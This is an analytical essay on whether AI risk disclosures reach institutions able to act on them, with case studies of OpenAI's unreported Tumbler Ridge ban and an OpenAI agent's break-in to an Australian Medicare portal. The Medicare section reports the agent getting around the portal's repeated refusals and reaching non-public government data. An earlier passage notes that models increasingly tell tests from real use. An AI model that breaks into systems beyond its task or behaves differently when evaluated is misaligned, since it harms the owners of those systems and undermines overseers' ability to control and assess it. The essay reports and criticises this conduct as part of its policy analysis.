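# Disclosure versus actionability: whether AI risk information reaches institutions able to act on it

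## What it takes to act on a warning about AI

AI risk disclosure means passing information about the dangers of an AI system from those who hold it to someone outside. The recipient may be a regulator, a police force, another company or the general public. The information may be shared openly or in confidence, and specialists still argue about which to choose. Laws increasingly require disclosure. California's SB 53 requires the largest AI companies to report "critical safety incidents", and the European Union's AI Act requires providers to report "serious incidents". Companies have also made voluntary promises to disclose.

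A report reduces risk only if someone understands it, has the staff and power to respond, and acts before the harm occurs. Actionability is the degree to which a given recipient can use a given piece of information to prevent or reduce harm, so it depends on the recipient as much as on the report's contents. Suppose an AI company learns that its system can find a serious flaw in a hospital's record-keeping software. A report of this is more actionable for the firm that maintains the software, which can write a fix, than for a patient, who can do almost nothing.

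Guha, Lawrence and colleagues use the word "disclosure" more narrowly. Their legal essay on proposed US rules, *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, mostly keeps it for information that goes to the public and calls a filing with the government "registration". Both are disclosure in the broad sense, and both depend on a reader who can act on the information.

### Why developers know more than anyone else

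An AI model is a program that gets its abilities from training, in which a computer adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the program fits a very large body of data. Nobody writes the abilities in by hand, which is one reason a finished model can surprise its makers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Chatbots that answer questions and write code are a familiar example. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable of these models; laws define the group by computing power and revenue. An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser or a code runner. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, so the developer cannot take it back.

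Before deploying a model for use, developers run evaluations, which test what it can do and how it behaves, and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make it misbehave. They then add safeguards such as refusals, filters and account bans. If these fail, an AI incident may result. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a World Internet Conference report by a mainly Chinese writing group with international contributors, defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system leads to consequences such as injury, disrupted infrastructure, infringed rights or lost property. A near miss is an event that could have led to such consequences but didn't.

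Nearly all the early evidence of trouble is therefore held by the company. Its staff can see the training data, failed tests, unreleased versions and records of what users typed. Outsiders see only the finished product and whatever the company chooses to publish. According to the World Internet Conference report, they cannot easily tell from a company's statements whether its safeguards are in place. Testing the product reveals only some of what is missing. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, point out that a model can retain a document from its training data without ever reproducing it, and that questioning a model cannot reveal whether the people in the data gave their consent.

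Developers know more about their systems than anyone else, but they may know less than regulators hope. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish between tests and real use, so even the developer's own evaluations can miss a dangerous ability. US federal guidelines ask developers to outline in advance which harms a project will cause, but Guha and colleagues doubt that they can.

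Companies' disclosures are a poor guide to what they know about AI risks. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of the world's largest firms, found that most large companies publicly acknowledge no AI risks, so an outsider cannot tell a company that manages its risks quietly from one that ignores them. Detailed disclosures are also hard to interpret. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), a study of annual reports, warns that a company that discloses more may simply face more scrutiny or employ better investor-relations staff.

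### The path from knowledge to action

Dealing with a danger takes six steps. Someone must discover it, decide to report it, and get the report to a recipient. The recipient must then understand the report and decide what to do, and someone must fix the problem.

A log or an odd test result serves as a warning only if an employee reads it and recognises what it means. Somebody with the authority to speak for the company then has to decide to disclose the risk, and the incentives discourage it. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) worried that, without legal protection, a developer, evaluator or government body may have strong reasons not to disclose a risk before a fix exists. Shen and colleagues describe the same calculation for training data, where an honest answer can invite a copyright or privacy suit that costs far more than the penalty for silence.

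Delivery means the report reaches a person whose job is to read it, with enough detail to work from. Too much detail can help an attacker, so the workshop participants favoured tiered disclosure, in which the detail each recipient gets depends on their role and security. A wide audience would get general findings, while trusted technical bodies would get full scenarios.

Once a report arrives, the recipient's staff must judge whether it is true and how serious it is. Other reports are usually waiting, so staff triage them, sorting them by urgency and credibility to decide which to handle first. They must then decide what to do about the report. Bengio and colleagues call the difficulty at this step an "evidence dilemma": officials who act early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed. The last step is the remedy, such as a repaired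 flaw, a withdrawn model or a visit from the police. Often only the developer that the information came from can carry it out.

Four capacities determine how well a recipient gets through its part.

- Expertise is the ability to understand a report and judge whether it is true and serious. US government agencies have few if any AI experts, by Shen and colleagues' account, so a complaint that a company has misdescribed its training data would probably defeat them.
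- Resources are the staff, money, tools and secure systems for handling reports. The two main US food regulators employ plenty of scientists who can read a nutrition label, and both nonetheless gave up checking labels by random sampling.
- Authority is the legal power to demand more information, order a change or impose a penalty. California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, names no agency to enforce it.
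- Speed is a matter of whether the whole path, from discovery to response, is shorter than the time left before harm. A fraud office that reads its reports once a month (an invented case) has no chance against a scam that runs for a week.

### Adding up the delays

Speed differs from the other three because it belongs to the whole path, including the part inside the company. A warning prevents a harm only if

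$$t_{\text{discovery}} + t_{\text{telling}} + t_{\text{understanding}} + t_{\text{decision}} + t_{\text{remedy}} < T_{\text{harm}}$$

where $t_{\text{telling}}$ covers both the decision to tell and the delivery, and $T_{\text{harm}}$ is the time from the first sign of danger to the harm.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a harm will occur 40 days after the first sign of it appears in a developer's records. The law gives the developer 15 days from discovery to notify a government office, and the assessment takes 30 days. A legislator who thinks 15 days is too long proposes a one-day deadline. Someone else proposes keeping the 15-day deadline and hiring enough analysts to cut the assessment to 10 days.

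| Step (days, invented) | Current rules | One-day deadline | More analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Decision to tell, and delivery | 15 | 1 | 15 |
| Understanding | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| Decision | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Remedy | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 59 | 45 | 39 |
| Before the harm on day 40? | No | No | Yes |

The one-day deadline saves two weeks, but the harm still happens. Even instant notification would not prevent it, because the other steps take a total of 44 days, which is longer than the time available.

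The stricter law may save no time at all. Suppose the office has one qualified analyst, who is busy with earlier reports until day 18. Under the old rules, the new report arrives on day 18 and the analyst starts on it at once. Under the new rules, it arrives on day 4 and waits two weeks for the analyst. The total is 59 days in both cases.

Real harms seldom occur at a single fixed time. If a danger persists or recurs, a late remedy still prevents some of the damage, so each day saved helps. Early notice can also give a recipient time to clear other work. Still, the arithmetic shows why the notification deadline may be the wrong delay to shorten, even though it is the easiest to write into a statute.

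### What older disclosure rules teach

Governments often relied on disclosure long before AI. Listed companies report their finances, carmakers post safety ratings on new cars, and food companies print nutrition labels. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) studied eighteen such policies in the United States and elsewhere and found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people meant to use it.

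Weil, Fung and colleagues (2006) evaluate eight major policies in *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies* and explain the ones that work by what they call the action cycle. Users receive new information, understand it, and change what they do. Disclosers then notice the change and alter their own behaviour. With car safety ratings, a buyer compares two stickers and picks the safer car, and the other car's manufacturer loses a sale and has a reason to improve the design. If buyers ignore the sticker, or if the manufacturer never connects the lost sales with the rating, the cycle stops and the sticker does not lead to safer designs. For the cycle to work, Weil, Fung and colleagues argue, the information has to become "embedded" in the everyday decisions of both users and disclosers.

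A warning about an AI system fits this model awkwardly. When a developer files a confidential report with a government office, buyers can't react to it, so the office's decision has to take the place of their choices. The office needs authority because the developer responds to an order, a penalty or the prospect of one. The evidence so far suggests that companies change mainly in response to pressure. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, found that the changes companies made afterwards followed pressure from regulators, courts or the press, rather than disclosure itself.

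Disclosure may be worthwhile even when no recipient is able to act on it. Sylvain (2026), in *Transparency as a Regulatory Duty*, argues that a duty to report on risks can form habits in the company that reports, much as US environmental law has made agencies assess the impact of their projects since 1970. *Whose Risks Count?* allows for a similar effect, since a risk that enters a company's official filings may also enter its internal monitoring. Both papers present this as a possibility and don't measure it. The benefit is also slow, so it may make next year's model safer but does little about a danger that is three weeks away.

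In *Disclosure Dilemmas*, Graham, who co-wrote *Full Disclosure*, applies this history to AI and argues mainly that transparency is no quick fix. She wrote the essay in 2023, after seven leading AI companies had promised the White House greater transparency. Her example is corporate financial reporting, perhaps the most successful disclosure system. The US laws of 1933 and 1934 that began it did not standardise reports or cover railroads or banks. The system improved over decades, as investors came to rely on it, accountants and rating agencies acquired a stake in it, and Congress tightened the rules after repeated crises. Graham concludes that AI rules need constant monitoring, frequent updates and enforcement from the start. The advice is sound, but the precedent is not very comforting, because investors could wait for the system to mature, whereas Bengio and colleagues describe AI abilities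 that grow rapidly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly.

### Why disclosure is cheap to require and expensive to use

Guha and colleagues explain that disclosure is appealing partly because a regulator can require it without knowing much. An agency has to understand a technology to set a technical standard for it, but it can require disclosure by telling companies to hand over everything "material" and leaving the work to them. Politicians can also often agree that the public should hear about a technology, even when they would never agree to ban it.

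An agency needs some idea of what companies are building to ask useful questions, and it needs auditors or informants to catch false or missing answers. Guha and colleagues list three criteria for effective disclosure: people must be able to understand it, act on it and verify it. They say that whether people can act on it depends on the choices open to them. Fuel-economy figures, for example, help a buyer choose between two minivans but do little for one choosing between a minivan and a two-seater convertible.

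Their most telling example is the US government's attempt to list its own uses of AI. A 2020 presidential order required federal agencies to publish inventories of how they used AI. An earlier attempt to compile one had taken some 30 Stanford students more than a year. At most half of the agencies known to use AI published anything, and Customs and Border Protection declined to count its facial scanning as AI. If the government struggles to get a correct list from its own offices, it is unlikely to do better with a developer that has trade secrets to protect and knows more about the subject than the official asking.

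Securities law is the obvious counterexample, because disclosure seems to work there. Guha and colleagues accept that it may, but note that securities markets also have analysts who use dense filings to price securities, shareholders with the money to sue over false statements, and investors who can sell within minutes. Scholars still dispute how much of the success is due to disclosure and how much to these capable readers, who have few counterparts in AI so far.

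Shen and colleagues group failures of disclosure into three fallacies. They write about training data, a narrower subject than incidents or dangerous abilities, but the faults they describe are general.

The specification gap arises when laws require information that cannot serve their stated goal. For example, a person who wants to know whether a model was trained on their personal data needs to be able to query the training set, but current laws require only general descriptions of it. Even if a company complies fully, that person still can't find out.

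The enforcement gap is the gap between a legal duty and anyone's ability to check compliance with it. Shen and colleagues illustrate it with nutrition labels, which advocates of AI transparency often cite as a model. In random samples in 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later stopped sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it obtained two court injunctions over misleading labels. Enforcement of California's AB 2013 looks no stronger. The state's attorney general will probably enforce it under a general law on unfair competition, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, whereas companies that breach the EU's transparency provisions can be fined up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover.

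The impact gap remains even when information is accurate and has been checked, because no one has to act on it. Home buyers in the United States receive around 50 disclosure forms with a federal loan and sign them anyway. Users who dislike how one AI company gathers its data may find that every competitor does the same. Disclosers also adapt in unintended ways. After a US rule made food companies declare sesame, more products listed it, because over-reporting is less risky for a company than under-reporting. Similar over-reporting about AI would lengthen the queue of warnings that an office has to review.

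Shen and colleagues want laws to name a responsible agency, fund it, set penalties that match the violation and require a standard format for disclosures. They also want disclosures written for journalists, academics and nonprofits who can interpret them, because most consumers cannot.

### What 24 countries have in place

Governments could have built up the capacity to act alongside the duty to disclose. The World Internet Conference report scores the two separately, which allows a rough check of whether they did. Its researchers used public records to place each of 24 countries, including the United States, China and Ethiopia, in one of five tiers on each of 22 indicators. The top two tiers count as "relatively stable arrangements". The report gives no overall scores or ranking.

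| Indicator | Countries with relatively stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Identifying and monitoring risk signals | 16 of 24 |
| Disclosure, transparency reports and records of safety commitments | 10 of 24 |
| Incident response, recovery and review | about 40% |
| Resources and capacity to implement policy | 7 of 24 |
| Incident reporting and sharing of near misses | 6 of 24 |
| Risk mitigation, limits on permissions and control over deployment | 5 of 24 |

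Twice as many countries have settled arrangements for disclosure as for controlling what companies deploy. Incident reporting, the kind of disclosure most likely to carry an urgent warning, is also among the areas where the fewest countries have settled arrangements.

Some of the difference comes from the scoring. A country can reach the second-highest tier for disclosure with a law that requires AI disclosure or labelling, some company transparency reports and official guidance on how to write them, even if no official has ever checked a report. To reach the same tier for deployment control, a country must show that an authority has suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since January 2024; a rule alone does not count as implementation. A country where no system had needed such action would miss that tier however well it had prepared. The researchers also caution that an arrangement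 they could not find in public records may still exist.

The harder test is nevertheless closer to actionability, because it measures whether an authority has ever carried a case through to a remedy. In five countries, the researchers found both the necessary rules and a case in which an authority had intervened. They did not find both in the other 19.

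## A warning never sent: OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a town of 2,700 people in British Columbia, killed her mother and brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five pupils and a teaching assistant before shooting herself. Eight months earlier, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had banned her account for breaking its rules. Its staff considered telling the police but decided not to. The path from knowledge to action therefore stopped at its second step, the decision to report, and the police had no chance to act on what OpenAI knew.

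### From the ban to the attack

The fullest first-hand account is a letter of 26 February from OpenAI's vice-president of global policy to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI. O'Leary (2026) explained that an automated system detected the account in June 2025 and passed it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to refer her to the police. They banned the account but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required for a referral.

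Roughly a dozen OpenAI employees debated what to do after the user described scenarios involving gun violence over several days, and some urged contacting the police. The Wall Street Journal first reported this, citing anonymous sources, and Hindustan Times' *Canada summons OpenAI executives on Tumbler Ridge shooting suspect's ChatGPT use* relays its findings.

Later accounts make stronger claims. Ta Nea's *Οικογένειες θυμάτων μηνύουν την OpenAI για χρήση του ChatGPT από τον δράστη* (2026), a Greek newspaper article, reports that the victims' families allege in their lawsuits that the safety team recommended telling the authorities and the company only closed the account. In CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims’ families suing ChatGPT parent company in California* (2026), Cia Edmonds, whose 12-year-old daughter survived being shot in the head and neck, says 12 employees wanted to make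 the call. That all twelve wanted to is a much stronger claim than that some of a dozen did, and no court has yet tested either version.

The police learned of the account only after the attack. A spokesman for the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national force, confirmed that OpenAI got in touch "after the incident", according to MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026), a news item on a Maryland state website. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI found a second account once the shooter's name was public, although the company already had a system for spotting banned users who come back.

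The police could have spent half a year assessing a report sent in June 2025 and still have finished before the attack, so speed was not the obstacle.

### How a referral threshold works

OpenAI uses software to scan conversations for signs of violence and sends the suspicious ones to human reviewers. According to Gizmodo's description of the process before the shooting, reviewers could contact the police if they judged that a user posed an imminent threat to others. A case can therefore meet the software's threshold for flagging but not the reviewers' threshold for referral, and end in a ban that nobody outside the company hears about.

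The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* reports that OpenAI said its test for a referral was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. A risk is credible if the reviewer has reason to think the user might really do it, and imminent if it could happen soon, and the test requires both. Reviewers seem to have looked for a target, a means and a date, because O'Leary said the company has since loosened its criteria to allow for users who never mention these in a chat. If a user wrote for a week about shooting classmates but named no school and no day, a reviewer might find the risk credible but have no grounds to call it imminent.

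Requiring imminence makes sense for a company that wants to break a user's confidence only in an emergency. But the requirement is most likely to rule out warnings that come months ahead, which would give the police the most time to act, and a warning that meets it may leave them a few hours.

Banning the user can make matters worse. If she leaves, the company can no longer see what she writes, and nobody else has started to pay attention. If she returns under another account, as happened here, the company may not connect the new conversations with the old ones.

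### What a lower threshold costs

Very few people who write about violence go on to commit it. Any system that tries to identify those few will raise far more false alarms than true ones, because even a small error rate adds up across millions of harmless users.

Suppose a country has 10 million chatbot users, and each year 10 of them are planning a serious attack and reveal something about it in their chats. Suppose also that the police spend 10 hours on an average report and an officer works 1,600 hours a year. These numbers are invented, as are the detection and error rates in the first two rows below.

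| | Strict threshold | Middle threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attackers referred, out of 10 (assumed) | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Other users referred by mistake (assumed) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| False reports a year | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| All reports a year | 105 | 1,008 | 10,009 |
| Reports for each true threat | 21 | 126 | 1,112 |
| Full-time officers needed | 0.7 | 6 | 63 |

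In general, if $p$ is the share of users who are real threats, $s$ the share of those threats that the company refers, and $f$ the share of everyone else that it refers by mistake, the number of reports for each true threat is

$$N = 1 + \frac{f(1-p)}{s\,p}$$

With the middle threshold, $p$ is one in a million, $s$ is 0.8 and $f$ is 0.0001, so $N$ is 126. Because $p$ is so small, $N$ stays low only if $f$ is also tiny.

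The number of false reports for each additional attacker found rises faster than the averages suggest. Moving from the strict threshold to the middle one finds three more attackers and adds 900 false reports, or 300 per attacker. Moving from the middle threshold to the loose one finds only one more attacker and adds 9,000 false reports. At some point, lowering the threshold may even find fewer attackers, because officers with 10,000 reports to get through will give each one less attention.

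The actual number of referrals looks manageable so far. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no baseline, so it's unclear whether the looser criteria raised the number. But O'Leary puts ChatGPT's users in the hundreds of millions, so 200 referrals in three months is about one per million users, or fewer. Even if all of them had gone to the RCMP, the annual load would be lighter than in the middle column.

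Reporting can grow much larger than that. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports, about 700 a day, to the US centre that collects reports of child sexual exploitation, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. Those reports typically include the offending material. A report about a violent conversation is harder to assess because the officer has to work out what the user intended.

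False alarms also hurt the people who are reported. Some users are writing fiction, and others are trying to talk themselves out of doing harm. A police visit might help a teenager in crisis, or it might frighten one who had found somewhere to talk. People who expect their chats to reach the police may stop confiding in the chatbot, which would leave no warning to pass on.

*Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI* (Geist, 2026) objects on privacy grounds. Geist, a law professor, likens a message to a chatbot to private messaging rather than to a social media post, because it has no audience. Canada's previous online safety bill, which lapsed in 2025, exempted private messages and did not require companies to search for harmful content, with a narrow exception for child abuse material. The government had added those safeguards after critics said an earlier plan would encourage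 surveillance and rapid reports to the police. Geist's objection is strongest against a law that would make companies start monitoring, and weaker in the Tumbler Ridge case, where OpenAI was already scanning conversations and its employees had discussed what they found.

### What OpenAI and Canada changed

Solomon summoned OpenAI's safety executives to Ottawa on 24 February. The Logic reported that Sean Fraser, the justice minister, said afterwards that the government would make changes if the company did not do so very quickly. O'Leary's letter followed two days later. OpenAI said that mental health and behavioural experts now helped with difficult cases, and that under its looser criteria it would now refer the June 2025 account. The company promised direct points of contact with Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its software.

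O'Leary dated the work on the criteria to "several months ago". Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect and got no answer. If the looser criteria were in force before 10 February, OpenAI had not applied them to the shooter's account, which it had already banned and would have reported under those criteria. In March, Solomon asked OpenAI to go back over every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it to the RCMP (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*).

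Canadian politicians were not satisfied. Solomon complained that he had seen no detailed plan for carrying out the promises, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*, and by late April he had Canada's AI Safety Institute assessing the company's protocols. British Columbia premier David Eby called the changes "cold comfort" and wanted federal rules on when AI companies must contact the police, The Logic reported. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in April, but Eby called the apology "grossly insufficient", according to DW. Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* reports that the company has since promised a public safety report in early 2027 and every six months after that.

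The federal government introduced Bill C-34, the *Safe Social Media Act* (Parliament of Canada, 2026), on 10 June. Despite the ministers' threats, the bill does not require companies to report dangerous users. It would instead create a Digital Safety Commission and require it to issue guidelines on when a company should notify the RCMP, what information to include and how to deliver it. The guidelines would cover content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk of death or serious injury to another person. This threshold is lower than the one OpenAI used in 2025, and it does not require the risk to be imminent.

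Companies would also have to tell the commission what criteria they use, if any, and how many notifications they send. If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot would have to break off the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. A mistaken referral does far less harm than an unnecessary police visit, so a company can make one on much weaker evidence.

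None of this is in force. CNA's *Canada's move to rein in AI chatbots, spurred by school shooting* reports that officials expect the bill to take a year to pass and the regulator another 18 months to set up, which points to the end of 2028. In mid-November a House of Commons committee was still hearing witnesses, according to CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking as they urge MPs to pass digital* (2026).

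The courts may act first. Seven families sued OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco in April, alleging negligence and a defective product. Their lawyers chose California partly because Canada caps damages for pain and suffering at about C$470,000. *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026) reports that pupils and staff filed 30 more suits in September and are seeking the company's internal documents on its decision. Eby blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation (*Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, says it walked away*, Winnipeg Free Press, 2026).

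On 21 September the province and the local school district sued OpenAI. Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge mass* reports that the claims include aiding and abetting a mass shooting, and that the damages sought include the cost of a new school. If the plaintiffs win, AI companies will have a financial reason to report more users, whatever Parliament decides.

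### Whether the law should require a report

The case for a legal duty to report starts from the company's incentives. Calling the police can embarrass a company and remind its users that someone may be reading, while staying silent usually does it no harm. Edmonds has asked whether OpenAI feared losing "the illusion of anonymity". A duty would also have given the employees who wanted to call the police a stronger argument. Bruno (2026), in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, adds that if a company sets its threshold in private, the public cannot tell whether the system works.

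Bruno nevertheless opposes a blanket rule to report every disturbing conversation, which would threaten privacy and overwhelm the police. Fines would make over-reporting more likely. Bill C-34 carries penalties of up to C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater, according to Mondaq's *Bill C-34 At A Glance*. JCCF's *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an article from a civil-liberties group, warns that vague obligations backed by such sums will push companies towards excessive caution. This warning applies more strongly to the mandatory rules Eby wants than to the bill's guidelines. A duty that covers only what a company has noticed could also backfire, because the company can reduce its obligations by noticing less.

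A narrow duty would avoid some of these problems. It could apply only to conversations that a human reviewer has already read, and use the bill's standard of reasonable suspicion. This would require no new scanning, and would probably have covered the account from June 2025, since OpenAI accepts that it would refer that account now. But it would not stop a company from employing fewer reviewers.

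All of this assumes that the police could have acted on the report. British Columbia asserts in its lawsuit that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". The evidence supports the weaker claim that a report might have reached officers who could combine it with what they already knew. OpenAI found the second account after the shooter's name came out, which suggests that it could connect her name to her accounts. According to The Independent, the RCMP already knew her from previous mental health contacts with police. Officers can also visit a home and talk to a family on much weaker grounds than they need for a search or an arrest.

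Whether they would have had grounds for anything more depends on what she wrote. OpenAI has refused to show the chats to the province, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026). Even a well-handled visit in June 2025 might have changed nothing by the following February. Bruno rightly cautions against assuming that one report would certainly have prevented the attack, though a report would have given the police eight months to try.

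The argument over thresholds depends on how often referrals lead the police to a real threat, which Bill C-34 would not necessarily reveal. Companies would have to tell the commission how many users they referred, to which police force and in what circumstances. The bill does not require them to report what the police found, although later regulations could.

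## A warning sent late to a public mailbox: the Australian Medicare portal

A company that reports a danger can still report it late, or to people who can use only part of the report. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found out in August and told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a public mailbox. The agency that received the email took the website offline within six days. The prime minister's office and the government's AI Safety Institute did not hear of the incident until nine days after the email.

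### From the break-in to the announcement

On 23 November, at a senator's request, the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* arranges them into a timeline in Australian time, which puts the break-in early on 19 June.

OpenAI was running the agent in an internal test, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had set it to research spending on medicine. The agent first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, another government body, and failed. It then got into the Medicare portal. After its models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI began searching old test and training runs. Its security team recorded the Medicare incident during that search, by 12 August at the latest.

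The email reached Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at 2.42am on Thursday 10 September. The agency's cybersecurity team found it at 2.12pm on Friday and began checking the claim on Monday. On Tuesday the team confirmed the flaw with the help of penetration testers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses. At 5.26pm that day the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the national cyber-intelligence agency, learned of the incident, and at 6pm the portal went offline.

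| Step | From | To | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI discovers the break-in | 19 June | 12 August | 54 days |
| OpenAI tells Services Australia | 12 August | 10 September | 29 days |
| Services Australia finds the email | 10 September | 11 September | 1.5 days |
| Services Australia confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 11 September | 15 September | 4 days |
| Total | 19 June | 15 September | about 89 days |

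OpenAI accounts for 83 of the 89 days. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) puts the delay before the email at 84 days, because it counts from the American date of the break-in to the Australian date of the email.

Ministers heard even later. On 16 September the agency's head of cybersecurity, Garrett McDonald, planned to raise the matter with the office of Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, at a regular catch-up the next day. After her advisers heard about it, Gallagher asked for an urgent formal meeting. Her staff told the offices of the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, and several other ministers on 19 September. Albanese made the incident public on 24 September, two weeks after the email.

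The government could have heard sooner from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, travelled to California in early September to discuss working with AI companies on their most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026). He met Altman about a week before the government received formal notice, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. By then OpenAI's security team had known about the break-in for about three weeks. Neither outlet reports whether Altman knew. Either he knew and did not tell Marles, or OpenAI let him meet a senior minister without telling him that one of its agents had broken into a website belonging to that minister's government.

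### What the agent reached

The portal is separate from the systems that hold patients' records. Researchers use it to look up aggregate figures, such as total spending on a type of treatment. OpenAI said the agent had seen aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company's review had found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. The agent also wrote files to an internal server, according to TechRadar. Marles called the impact "relatively minor", and Services Australia had already rated it as low.

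OpenAI gave the first assurances, and Services Australia then checked the portal's logs for anything the agent had done that the email left out. By 18 September, a briefing for the minister stated that there was no evidence of access to personal information or of continuing access. "Minor" seems a fair description of the effect on privacy.

The number of affected websites was less certain. Information Age reported that, at the first announcement, Albanese named three other federal and state bodies whose sites the agents might have touched, and Marles said those contacts looked "entirely normal" and involved only public information. By the time OpenAI appeared before a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October, the company had confirmed that its agents had accessed data within at least five government websites, some of it non-public. The later documents also describe the failed attempt on the Institute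 of Health and Welfare, which is hard to reconcile with Marles's description.

The agent's behaviour matters as well as the amount of data lost. Albanese stressed that the portal had repeatedly refused the agent and that it then found a way around the refusals. An agent that works around refusals could do much more damage on a system that holds medical histories. In November, Albanese called the direct implications minor but said that similar behaviour elsewhere might have more serious ones.

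The email came too late to prevent the break-in, which was over before anyone at OpenAI knew of it. It could still stop someone else from using the same flaw before the portal went offline. Tony Burke, the minister for home affairs and cybersecurity, said in November that the time between detecting a flaw and exploiting it had shrunk from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, Head Topics reports. By that measure, even the six days that Services Australia took were far too long. The figure may overstate the danger here, since the flaw was not public and an attacker would have had to find it independently, though an AI agent had just done so without being asked to look for one.

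### Why OpenAI waited

OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more before speaking to those affected.

Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's review covers about 50 petabytes of data. The company's models help read the data, running on around 7,000 dedicated processors at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day. By the hearing, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents did things their users had not intended.

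The volume of data explains the delay in finding the break-in better than the delay in reporting it. Finding one break-in among billions of runs may well take weeks, but once the security team had found and recorded it, the size of the archive no longer prevented anyone from telling Services Australia. The team still needed to know whether the agent had returned or reached anything else, but OpenAI could have sent a short first message before searching further.

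The company now accepts this. SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) reported that it published an apology on 29 September. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had learned it was "better to inform even with partial information", and to go through all the right channels. He promised immediate notice and regular updates in future, and more monitoring of new models during training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, said it should have been "a lot faster".

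### A mailbox for software flaws

Albanese complained about the way OpenAI gave notice as well as the timing. The first complaint is only partly fair. Services Australia had set up the mailbox for members of the public, usually security researchers, to report weaknesses in its systems. OpenAI's email described one such weakness and what the agent had and hadn't reached, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. The people who opened it were the right people to repair a website, and they had enough information to start.

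But the email also revealed that a major AI company had lost control of an agent, which had then broken into a foreign government's server. No one who could act on that was reading the mailbox. OpenAI had a team in Australia, whom the ASD reached within a day of hearing about the incident, and Altman had just met the deputy prime minister. The company could have phoned someone senior the same morning it emailed the mailbox. Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, said that reports must be timely, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's was none of these, according to *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, an article in the Russian outlet The Insider that cites Australia's ABC. His criticism about completeness is harsh, since the agency found no activity beyond what the email described.

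Services Australia was responsible for what happened after the email arrived. Its staff checked the mailbox once a day, so a message sent in the early hours of Thursday went unread until Friday afternoon. The agency's cybersecurity operations centre works around the clock, but its analysts did not get involved until after the weekend, on Monday night. When the team triaged the report, it rated the incident by the data at risk. "Low" was the correct rating on that scale, which apparently took no account of who had broken in.

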